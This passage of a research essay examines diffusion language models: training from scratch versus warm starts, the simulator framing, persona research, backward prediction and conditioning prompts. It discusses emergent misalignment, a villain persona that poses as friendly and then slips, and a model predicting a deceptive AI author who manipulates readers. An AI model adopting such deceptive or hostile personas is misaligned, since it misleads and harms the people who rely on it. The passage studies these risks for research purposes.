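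The first drop comes from measuring the same models more fairly. Much of the rest comes from shortening the canvas, which makes a model more like an autoregressive one. Wang and colleagues conclude that training from scratch is far more practical than people had assumed. That is true of short canvases, but they did not test 256-token canvases like DiffusionGemma's. Even a threefold difference is also a lot of money when a finished autoregressive model is free.

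Warm starting matters for safety research because most of the measurements so far come from DiffusionGemma, which was initialized from the autoregressive model Gemma 4. If DiffusionGemma refuses a dangerous request much as Gemma 4 does, it may have inherited the refusal, and a model trained only by denoising might behave differently. Differences between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are more informative, since either the further training or the new way of generating must have caused them. Running DiffusionGemma's weights left to right helps distinguish these two causes.

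### Sigma and the return of continuous diffusion

In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman suggests that researchers dropped continuous diffusion after 2023 partly because an early model, Plaid, had been found to take 64 times as much compute to train as a comparable autoregressive model.

NVIDIA's Sigma, from October 2026, builds on Plaid's design and comes in sizes of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Earlier continuous diffusion models had fewer than 2 billion. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) represent each token as a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions. The model removes noise from 32 points at a time and turns them into tokens at the end. The 8-billion version averages 71.2 on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 70.2 for a masked diffusion model with a matching architecture and 69.8 for the autoregressive model that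 Sigma started from.

Sigma's best score takes 256 denoising steps for each canvas of 32 tokens, or eight passes per token, while an autoregressive model needs one. With 32 steps per canvas, its average score falls to 70.2. To make the model faster, Yang and colleagues trained a copy to denoise each canvas in 8 passes. The copy was about as accurate as the original on GSM8K and one coding benchmark, but slightly less accurate on another, where using fewer passes introduced syntax errors.

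Like DiffusionGemma, Sigma is not a clean test of pure diffusion. It started from an autoregressive model that NVIDIA had trained on a trillion tokens, and its further training combined next-token prediction with denoising. When the researchers left out next-token prediction while training the 3-billion-parameter version, its scores fell on every benchmark.

Sigma can still generate text from left to right, so it can also check its own drafts. It drafts 32 tokens in one diffusion pass, then checks them from left to right and keeps only those before the first mismatch with what it would have generated autoregressively. The 8-billion-parameter version generates exactly the same text up to 4.2 times as fast this way as it does one token at a time. Diffusion here only speeds up an autoregressive model, so arguments about left-to-right text apply to the output unchanged.

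### Models trained from scratch

LLaDA is the best-known diffusion language model that wasn't adapted from an autoregressive one, but it had only 2.3 trillion tokens of training data and lagged well behind the autoregressive models of its day. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens. Like LLaDA, it has 8 billion parameters and attends in both directions throughout.

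| Average score | iLLaDA 8B | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B (warm start) | Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 63.9 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| After training to follow instructions | 67.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |

After pretraining, iLLaDA performs about as well as Qwen2.5, which was trained on 50% more text. It is ahead on general reasoning and school mathematics and behind on code. The ten-point gap in the second row comes mostly from harder mathematics and programming. The iLLaDA team attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not. That explanation is plausible but untested. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so iLLaDA has caught up with a fairly old model.

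In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues presented LLaDA MoE v2, a diffusion model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token. They trained it from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens, about 65% as many as Qwen3 30B had. After pretraining, it scores 78.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Qwen3 scores 81.4. It scores 54.7 against Qwen3's 59.0 on a set of challenging mathematics problems, but only 31.9 against 49.2 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. On average it beats a version of SDAR of the same size that started from Qwen3, which suggests that a warm start saves compute but isn't necessary for a good diffusion model.

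This team also left reinforcement learning for later. The diffusion models that were not adapted from autoregressive models are now strong enough to be worth testing for safety, but they have not had the kind of reinforcement learning that gave DiffusionGemma much of its reasoning skill.

### Training on the same text many times

A shortage of training data could give developers a reason to train more diffusion models from scratch. An autoregressive model gains little from training on the same text more than a few times, and eventually starts to memorise it. Masked training hides different words on each pass, so the model has something new to predict each time.

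Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on between 25 million and 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 passes and the diffusion models at 500. The researchers expressed the value of rereading as an equivalent amount of fresh text:

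$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $E$ is the number of passes over them, and $R$ measures how slowly the benefit of repeating them fades. The estimate of $R$ is about 500 for diffusion models, against an earlier estimate of about 15 for autoregressive models. By this formula, training on one text 100 times helps a diffusion model about as much as training once on each of 91 different texts of the same length. For an autoregressive model, the equivalent is about 16 texts.

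*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with larger models. A diffusion model with a billion parameters trained on 500 million different tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. When fresh text was plentiful, the autoregressive models did better.

Critics accept that masking helps but doubt that the advantage is specific to diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a model trained autoregressively with randomly masked input resisted overfitting just as well as a full diffusion model. But Ni and colleagues had reported that adding noise to autoregressive training narrowed the gap with diffusion models without closing it.

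Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, offer the simpler explanation that the earlier studies did too little to stop the autoregressive models from memorising. A standard protection is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. With the usual setting, a 257-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.88 when trained autoregressively and 3.60 when trained by diffusion, reproducing the reported advantage. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound, so the two are effectively level. The test covered models of up to 664 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text, and Ni and colleagues' larger runs still need the same check.

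Masking improved autoregressive models even when they were already trained with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained them on masked copies of the text as well as the originals, and the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data. A developer who is short of text can therefore train on masked copies and still have a model that writes from left to right.

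## The simulator framing

The main claim of the simulator framing is that goals belong to the characters in a language model's text, not to the network that predicts the text. This applies to masked and diffusion models about as well as to next-token models. But the framing is usually explained as a story unfolding one word after another, which is inaccurate within a canvas (the span of text a model fills in together), because a character's later words can shape the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning weakens the framing more than diffusion does, and it affects both kinds of model.

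### The argument in "Simulators"

The framing comes from "Simulators" (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous janus, then at Conjecture. At the time, people writing about advanced AI mostly used four categories: agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools. janus argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fits none of them. Depending on the prompt, it will write a smuggler's plans or a customs officer's just as readily. It also gives wrong answers when the prompt resembles text in which people get things wrong. janus proposed a fifth category, the simulator, and argued for it from how such models are trained and used.

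The argument starts with how training scores predictions. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best average score. Suppose the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. The table compares log loss, which language models are trained on, with a rule whose score is the probability given to the word that appears.

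| Probability reported for "yes" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average probability given to the actual word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is proper because a predictor scores best by reporting the true probability, 70% in this case, while the other rule rewards exaggeration. Log loss is also computed separately for each prediction. A chess program trained to win gets credit for a move whose benefit comes twenty moves later, but a next-token predictor gets credit only for the probability it gave to the token that came next.

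The next premise is that the context during pretraining always comes from existing documents and never includes the model's own output. Training therefore never rewards a prediction for its effect on later text.

After training, the sampling loop changes the text step by step under a fixed rule. janus compares the network to the laws of physics, and the text to the things those laws govern. The laws of physics have no goals, even when they govern a student who wants to pass an exam. In the same way, the simulator is the rule, and the simulacra are the characters and processes that appear in the text. One story can contain two simulacra with opposite goals, and either can disappear when the scene ends.

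janus draws this conclusion only for a network that has really learned to predict, not for one that picked up some other goal during training.

### The predictor and the process

Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "GPT". Static GPT is the network, a function from a text to probabilities for the next token. Dynamic GPT is the process of repeatedly sampling from the network and deleting the oldest tokens once the text outgrows the context window. Static GPT does a limited amount of computation in one pass, while Dynamic GPT can carry out almost any computation given enough steps. Nardo thinks the process is more likely than the network to be an agent. Even a complete understanding of the network would not be enough to predict the process, since simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour.

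Diffusion models have the same two parts, but the dynamic part looks quite different. Nardo describes Dynamic GPT as a random walk between pages of text. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, each page has 262,000 possible successors, one for each possible next token. In DiffusionGemma, a single denoising step can in principle turn a canvas into any of about $10^{1387}$ others. The readable text is also only part of the process's state, because the self-conditioning vectors carry information from one step to the next.

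The two walks also end differently. Nardo uses "absorbing state" for a page that the process almost never leaves, such as 2,048 zeros in a row, after which GPT-3 keeps writing zeros. Getting stuck like this is a fault in next-token generation, but a denoising loop is supposed to end in such a state. DiffusionGemma's sampler stops before its 48-step limit if the network is confident and its top predictions have stopped changing.

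### Is a masked model a simulator?

janus defines simulators as models trained to predict data, "invariant to architecture or data type", which plainly covers masked and diffusion models. Yet almost every illustration in the essay is a left-to-right process in time, and the essay also borrows a dictionary-style definition of simulation as imitating a process "over time". The definition therefore has two parts. One is about what training rewards, and the other is about how the model generates.

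In an appendix to the essay, janus considers whether masked language models are simulators. janus lists six properties of GPT and credits BERT with all but one, which is naturally generating text by evolving it step by step. In janus's table, diffusion models, which in 2022 mostly meant image generators, also lack this property, and a question mark shows uncertainty about whether training pushes them towards the true probabilities of the data.

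The loss for masked diffusion over text is a proper scoring rule, so that question mark can now become a yes. The loss is a weighted average of BERT-style log losses, as *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* also shows. The true probabilities minimise each of those losses, so they also minimise the average. DiffusionGemma's denoising loss also scores each position by log loss, so it is minimised by predicting the true probability of each token given the noisy canvas.

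The premise about model-written text also mostly holds. Plain masked models such as LLaDA are pretrained only on real documents. DiffusionGemma is a less clean case because self-conditioning also feeds the network its own predictions during training. The target is still a real document, though, so training doesn't reward the network for steering toward text that is easier to predict. Whether the network could gain by making its own later inputs more useful is a separate question, covered under the argument about myopia.

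LLaDA and DiffusionGemma also have the property that BERT lacked, since both generate text by applying one network repeatedly to a changing state. It is difficult to say what "time" means in that process.

### A character without a present moment

A next-token predictor writes words in the order people read them, which in a dialogue is usually also the order in which the characters speak. janus's picture of a simulacrum living through a scene depends on these orders matching. In diffusion, the steps run from high noise to low noise, and every step can affect the whole canvas.

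In an invented scene, a suspect says "I was at the □ all evening" and later adds that the singing was dreadful. A left-to-right model has to pick the place first. If it picks "cinema", the later complaint has to fit a cinema, or the suspect has to be caught in a lie. A diffusion model might settle on "singing" first and then fill the earlier gap with "opera", so the suspect's second sentence shapes the first.

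For a perfect network that fills one position at a time, this makes no difference to the finished text, because it would write the opera version equally often in either order. It does make a difference to unfinished text. In a half-written next-token story, the character has a past and their next words are still open, whereas a half-denoised canvas contains a sketch of the whole scene, including the end, and no point in it is the character's present. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's most probable tokens at intermediate steps were mostly guesses at the final ones, so the canvas mostly holds a rough draft of the same scene rather than an earlier moment in it.

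Mathematically, the noise level replaces time, since a diffusion model still has a state and a rule for changing it. But the steps no longer imitate anything that happened in the world, because nobody writes by starting with 256 random words and replacing most of them a dozen times. Next-token generation at least resembles a person speaking, or writing without ever going back.

Nardo's model of a villain posing as a friend shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose a text comes either from a friendly character, who writes only friendly words, or from a villain who imitates one but occasionally slips, and who stays openly hostile after the first slip. One hostile word rules out the friendly character, so everything after it is hostile. But the villain also writes friendly words, so no friendly word guarantees that the rest will be friendly. Deleting old tokens increases the risk because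 evidence of good behaviour can't build up beyond the length of the context window. Some chance of a slip therefore remains at every step, and in a long enough text one will happen.

This argument holds only if the hostile word stays where it is, which it does in plain masked diffusion. In uniform-noise diffusion, the sampler might replace the hostile word because the friendly words around it make it look like noise. The hostile word might instead lead the sampler to replace the friendly words before it with hostile ones. It would be useful to know which is more common.

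In block diffusion, all of this applies only within a single canvas. An answer that spans sixteen canvases is a left-to-right simulation in sixteen large steps, and a conversation over many turns looks much as janus described it. The simulator framing fits worst when the model writes a short reply on one canvas.

### Realism and the missing law

janus also expects text from a simulator to become statistically indistinguishable from its training data as the predictions improve. That fails for a sampler that draws several positions independently, since even a perfect predictor can then combine halves of texts that don't belong together.

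The same thing can happen to characters. If a prompt fits either a nurse or a pilot, a parallel step that samples words independently could put the nurse's job in one sentence and the pilot's workplace in another. A masked sampler can't change either word afterwards, so the rest of the text has to fit someone who would say both, perhaps a nurse on an air ambulance, even though neither the prompt nor the training data made that character likely. DiffusionGemma's entropy budget should make this rare, and its sampler can also revise a bad combination.

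The comparison with physics has another problem. janus calls the simulator a "time-invariant law" that governs all its simulacra. But a masked network's distribution over texts depends on the order in which it fills in tokens, so the law has to include the sampler as well as the weights. Two companies could run the same diffusion model with different samplers and get characters who behave differently. This is true to a lesser degree of next-token models, because a low temperature makes every character more predictable.

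### Goals don't need an order

The essay's most important claim for alignment is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own abilities. The name comes from the older orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus adds that such agents can in principle be predicted, so a good enough predictor will predict a competent saint, an incompetent tyrant or a thermostat equally well, and will not acquire a tyrant's aims by predicting one.

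Neither step refers to word order. Consider the sentence "He had to □ the witness before the trial." A next-token model has to predict the verb from what came earlier, such as whether the man is a bodyguard or a gangster. A masked model may also be given the next line, in which the witness never reaches the courthouse. Both models need to infer something about what the man wants, and the masked model can infer it from what he ends up achieving.

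Gap-filling can teach a network a lot about people, even though neighbouring words often give the answer away. By the chain rule, the total difficulty of predicting a text is the same in every order, so if gaps with close neighbours are easier, predictions made from a few scattered words must be harder. Guessing who is writing and why helps most with those harder predictions.

Order does affect skill, because some predictions are harder for real networks in one order than in another. A masked model and a next-token model of the same size could therefore be good at simulating different characters. The thesis also covers only what a predictor can simulate. Which characters it does simulate depends on the training data and the prompt.

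### Does the framing explain anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a review of the essay that its core thesis is wrong. He accepted that next-token training rewards only the present prediction, but saw no reason why this should produce a simulator. To continue an arithmetic problem, a network can do the arithmetic without imitating the person who wrote the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point with the example of a cryptographic hash followed by the text it came from. The author computed the hash from the text, but a network predicting the text would have to work backwards from the hash. Habryka also complained that readers drew bad predictions from the framing, such as that models could never outperform the people they imitate.

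Defenders replied that the essay claims almost nothing about what happens inside the network. In Charlie Steiner's version, the simulation is the changing text, and the network only supplies the rule for changing it. Rohin Shah, who later worked on the DiffusionGemma study with Engels, said the framing does give a useful first guess about what a pretrained model will do. One works out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then predicts what that process would write next. Habryka answered that this only restates how the model was trained, just as one could "predict" AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, by saying it will play whatever is most likely to win.

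Steiner's answer is the best argument for the framing. Given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, AlphaZero will not continue in Carlsen's style, because its training removed every style except the winning one. A pretrained language model keeps the styles, and the prompt determines which one it uses. A masked model easily meets that standard, because it can fill in a middle game to match Carlsen's opening and endgame.

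The defenders' reply doesn't fully apply to diffusion models. The reply depends on the simulation being in the text, where everyone can see it. In plain masked diffusion, the state is still text with gaps. But in DiffusionGemma, part of the state is a set of vectors, and in a continuous model such as Sigma, the entire state of an unfinished canvas is vectors. For such models, saying that the simulation is "just the text" would leave out part of the process.

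### Reinforcement learning and the Assistant

The essay describes pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have had considerable further training. The first two premises no longer hold under reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own text during training and the grader scores the whole reply, so training can reward a token for what it leads to. This applies equally to a next-token chatbot and to DiffusionGemma. The diffusion models that best fit janus's premises are the pretrained versions of iLLaDA and LLaDA MoE v2, which their developers had not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

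In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, defend a version of the framing for chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, which is mainly what users interact with. They are unsure how complete this account is and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas to keep users talking, for example, even though none of the personas has that goal.

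Their own observations are mixed. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the line as though it were part of a data file, as a purely pretrained model might, instead of writing a poem. That looks like a simulator that isn't simulating the Assistant. But in another experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected the output even though the model was continuing a user's message. The message promised a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, then broke off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the pretrained network behind it typically gave each side about 50%.

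Marks and colleagues give two reasons why further training might leave the simulator mostly intact. Training may mainly bring out abilities the network already has, and reusing a persona is an easy way for the network to fit the new data. But game-playing programs have learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning from a random start, with no personas to draw on, so enough reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues say their account did not become noticeably less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up this kind of training. This is their impression, not a measurement, and developers have continued to scale up the training since.

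### What persona research has found

Some of the best evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to patterns in the model's activations, especially one it calls a "toxic persona". According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The narrow training therefore seems to have selected a character that was already in the model. The effect also appears under reinforcement learning, and training on a small amount of harmless data can reverse it.

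*The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles, such as editor and oracle, in the activations of three autoregressive models. Marks and colleagues report that the direction separating the Assistant from other roles also exists in the pretrained versions of these models, where it represents helpful, professional humans. Steering a model away from the Assistant along this direction can make it stop identifying as an AI.

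Prompted role-play seems to be shallower than emergent misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle on the movement of the Sun. It used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal state, to check what the models represented as true. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe results, and ordinary fine-tuning did much the same. This fits the view that Aristotle is a simulacrum and the network keeps its own record of the facts. Training that produced emergent misalignment caused a large and broad shift in what the network represented as true, which makes the simulator harder to distinguish from the character.

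Other work shows that chat models' own tendencies affect how they play characters. A pure simulator should write a reckless character as recklessly as the author did. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models replay 40 stories and, at each of 3,846 decisions, compared what the character did with what the model did without the persona. In about three cases out of four, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious, and the replayed stories tended to become cooler and flatter, leaving their tensions unresolved.

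The persona selection model is also incomplete. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning, or whether that persona explains everything the fine-tuned model does.

### What a test on a diffusion model would measure

There seems to be no published test of personas or role-play in a diffusion language model. The closest work is *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which is about changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Researchers have done this many times with next-token models. In a masked diffusion model, the effect may depend on both the position in the text and the denoising step, so a persona test would have to vary both.

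DiffusionGemma is a convenient subject because the same weights can also generate text left to right. Researchers could repeat the ANIMASK comparison in both modes and measure how often the character's choice differs from the model's default. Any gap between the modes would come from the way the model generates. Researchers could also count how often characters contradict themselves within one canvas and across canvases. If sampling tokens in parallel mixes characters up, contradictions within a canvas should rise as the sampler accepts more tokens per step. If revision corrects them, these contradictions should fall when the sampler takes more steps.

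A second measurement would test when the character appears during denoising. Researchers could extract the direction for a persona, as in *The Assistant Axis*, and measure its strength at each step. In a next-token model, the evidence for a particular character builds up along the text. In DiffusionGemma, the direction might already be strong at the second step, when most of the canvas is still random. In that case, the character would be fixed before the text was, and a monitor could detect a hostile persona before any hostile text appeared.

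The coin-flip experiment would be worth repeating with the flip and the reply on the same canvas. A next-token model has to name the side of the coin before it starts the reply, but a diffusion model could begin to settle on the dice problem first and then choose "heads" to match. If it chose the preferred side more often when generating by diffusion than when generating left to right, a character's preferences would be affecting text that comes before its own turn.

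DiffusionGemma probably inherited most of its personas from Gemma 4, so these tests would show how diffusion affects existing personas. Testing whether masked training creates personas would require a model trained from scratch, such as iLLaDA. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a method for looking for persona directions in checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. The method works only once the model writes fluently enough to supply the examples, so a persona could form before the method can detect it.

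## Predicting backwards and fixing the ending

Some text is easy to produce in one order and very hard to predict in another. A next-token model has to predict every text in the order it appears on the page, even if the author worked in a different order. A masked model trains on all orders and can pick one when it writes, and a user can also give it the ending first. This affects the argument that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, and the argument about controlling a model by choosing the text it has to fit.

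### Hashes and prime factors

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, used his hash example to argue against a common view that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A hash function turns any text into a short string that is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. Writing down a phrase's hash and then the phrase takes no special ability, but a left-to-right model would have to break the hash function to predict the phrase.

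Suppose, for example, that the phrase is six words picked at random from a list of 1,024, which makes 10 bits per word, and the hash is 64 characters with 16 possible values each, or 256 bits. The table shows the log loss in bits.

| Predictor | Loss on the phrase | Loss on the hash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase first, can compute hashes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Hash first, unlimited computing power | 0 | 60 | 60 |
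| Hash first, can compute hashes but not reverse them | 60 | 256 | 316 |

With unlimited computing power, the order of prediction makes no difference, by the chain rule. The extra 256 bits in the last row come entirely from the predictor's limited computing power.

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) ran an experiment of this kind with prime numbers. They trained one transformer on lines containing two primes below 100,000 followed by their product, and an identical one on the same lines backwards. The losses here are in nats.

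| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, perfect predictor | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Primes first, trained network | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Product first, perfect predictor | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Product first, trained network | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward network learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward network got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, because that only takes division.

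Ordinary text is also harder to predict backwards than forwards, but the difference is much smaller than it is for hashes. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained 405-million-parameter models on web text, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher than the forward model's in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap grew with longer contexts.

### What masked training asks for

If a page gives the phrase first and the hash second, a next-token model is trained only on the easy task of predicting the hash from the phrase. A masked model is trained on both tasks whichever comes first on the page, because its loss averages over every order. Yudkowsky's claim therefore covers more text under masked training. It applies wherever one part of a text is hard to work out from the rest, as a program is from its output or a question is from its answer.

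Critics of the essay replied that you can infer little about what a network will learn from what its loss rewards. A defender answered that the argument is only about the direction of the reward, and that better prediction still lowers the loss at human level, so training keeps pushing the network to improve. This answer works well for skills that a network can learn gradually but poorly for hashes, because a network that has learned half of a hash function predicts the phrase no better than one that has learned none.

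Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, looked for less artificial examples, noting that real data rarely contains hashes and that the hash example makes only one masking pattern hard. One of their examples amounts to a text that lists the colours of many objects and then states, for various pairs, whether the two colours differ. Writing the statements from the colours is easy, but recovering the colours from the statements is a graph-colouring problem. Assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, they proved that for such data, within a range of masking rates, a substantial share of the masked texts are too hard for any efficient algorithm, even one that knows all the rules behind the data.

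They also trained masked models on a similar puzzle and found larger errors on the hidden causes than on the statements that follow from them. On ordinary text, a masked model's validation loss was 3.171 when it predicted from left to right and 3.245 when it predicted in random order. So masked training does require more than the ability of the text's author, and more often than next-token training does, but the networks mostly learn the easier directions.

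### Choosing an order

A masked model is trained on hard orders but doesn't have to use them when it writes. Order can matter a lot in Sudoku, where some cells follow directly from the given digits and others can only be worked out late in the solution. Kim and colleagues compared small masked models with larger next-token models on ordinary and hard puzzles. The ordinary puzzles need only seven fixed solving strategies, while the hard ones need other strategies or trial and error.

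| Model | Parameters | Ordinary puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no information about order | 42 million | 9.73% | – |
| Next-token, trained on a good solving order | 42 million | 87.18% | 32.57% |
| Masked, random order | 6 million | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Masked, most probable digit first | 6 million | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Masked, largest lead first | 6 million | 89.49% | 49.88% |

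The last three rows differ only in how the sampler picks the next cell. Suppose the network gives one cell a 50% chance of being 3 and a 48% chance of being 7, and gives another cell a 45% chance of being 5 and at most a 10% chance of being any other digit. The "most probable digit" rule fills the first cell, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely there. The "largest lead" rule fills the second, because the gap between its top two digits is larger.

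These rules don't always produce the easy order. In the invented hash example, when every token is masked, the best a network can do is give each hash character a probability of 1/16 and each word 1/1,024. A sampler that starts with the most probable tokens would write the hash first, and that hash would almost certainly match no phrase on the list. To write a correct pair, the sampler would have to start with the words or be able to revise the hash afterwards. A next-token model can avoid the problem by choosing the phrase in its reasoning before it writes the hash.

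DiffusionGemma solved 0% of Sudoku puzzles before fine-tuning and over 80% after it, so being able to fill the grid in any order was not enough on its own. We can't tell how much this ability contributed to the improvement without comparing DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 fine-tuned on the same puzzles.

Free order looks less useful for reasoning in words. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared standard free-order diffusion sampling with strict left-to-right sampling. With one attempt per problem, free order was competitive and often better. But left-to-right sampling gained more from extra attempts, and the problems free order could solve were largely a subset of those left-to-right sampling could solve. Written solutions usually put each step after the ones it depends on, so left to right is often the easy order.

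### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, a problem called the reversal curse. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, give the example of GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but struggled to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They trace the problem to training objectives such as next-token prediction. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but not A after B.

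Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for either the next line or the previous one. LLaDA got 48.8% of the next lines right and 42.4% of the previous lines. GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B got 75.9% and 38.0%. LLaDA's two scores are close mainly because it did much worse than the other models on next lines. On previous lines, it beat Qwen2.5 by only about four points.

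A later experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled which direction each model learned. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on facts in one direction and tested them in both (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*). T-REx is a set of facts linking pairs of entities. In the last column, the models learned facts from parent to child and had to name the parent.

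| Model | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reverse | Parent from child |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (masked) | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B (masked, warm start) | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (next-token) | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (next-token) | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (next-token) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The usual explanation is that masked training hides A as often as B, so the model learns to predict each from the other. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete. Filling the gap in "□ is B" has the clue on the right, whereas "B is □" has it on the left, and the model never saw that arrangement in training. In a one-layer network, they write the support that a clue B at position $j$ gives to the answer A at position $i$ as

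$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored link from B to A that doesn't depend on position, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Training a model to fill the gap in "□ is B" strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, which the model also uses to answer the reversed question. Next-token training on "A is B" strengthens only $Y_{B,A}$, the link from A to B.

This implies that the benefit depends on how the network represents position, and it does. In one-layer masked models on sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position information was mixed into the stored content. It was 43.1% with the method LLaDA and Dream use, which affects only attention, and 99.8% with a simpler method of that type. A comparable next-token model scored zero. Masked training therefore makes reverse recall possible, but how well it works depends on the architecture.

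Dream's weaker result on T-REx may come from its initial autoregressive training, although Jeon and colleagues did not isolate the cause. DiffusionGemma could have the same weakness because it learned most of its facts from left to right as Gemma 4, so LLaDA's results are a poor guide to what DiffusionGemma can recall backwards.

### Controlling a model by conditioning

The direction of inference also matters for a proposal for using predictive models safely. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in its training data. The model uses the prompt as evidence to infer what sort of world would contain that text, then predicts the rest accordingly. They suggest choosing prompts that make the model predict useful work by humans, such as research on AI safety.

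When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, as most real articles with that title would. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The added detail changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but didn't guarantee that the solution would be good. They stress that a user can condition the model only on what someone would observe, such as a report claiming success, and not on the success itself.

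Hubinger and colleagues mainly worry that the model will infer the wrong cause for the text in its prompt. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely the work of a brilliant human, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, a prompt that implies a brilliant piece of safety research might lead a model to predict an AI author. If the most likely such author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers, the model would predict manipulative text. The model needn't be superintelligent for this to be dangerous. They compare it to a human researcher who is doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should trust.

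### Fixing the ending

The evidence can come from later in a text as well as earlier. Hubinger and colleagues point out that finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would strongly imply that it was there yesterday. With a masked diffusion model, a user can supply later evidence by writing the last sentence and letting the sampler fill in everything before it. Masked training prepares the network for this by often making it predict earlier words from later ones.

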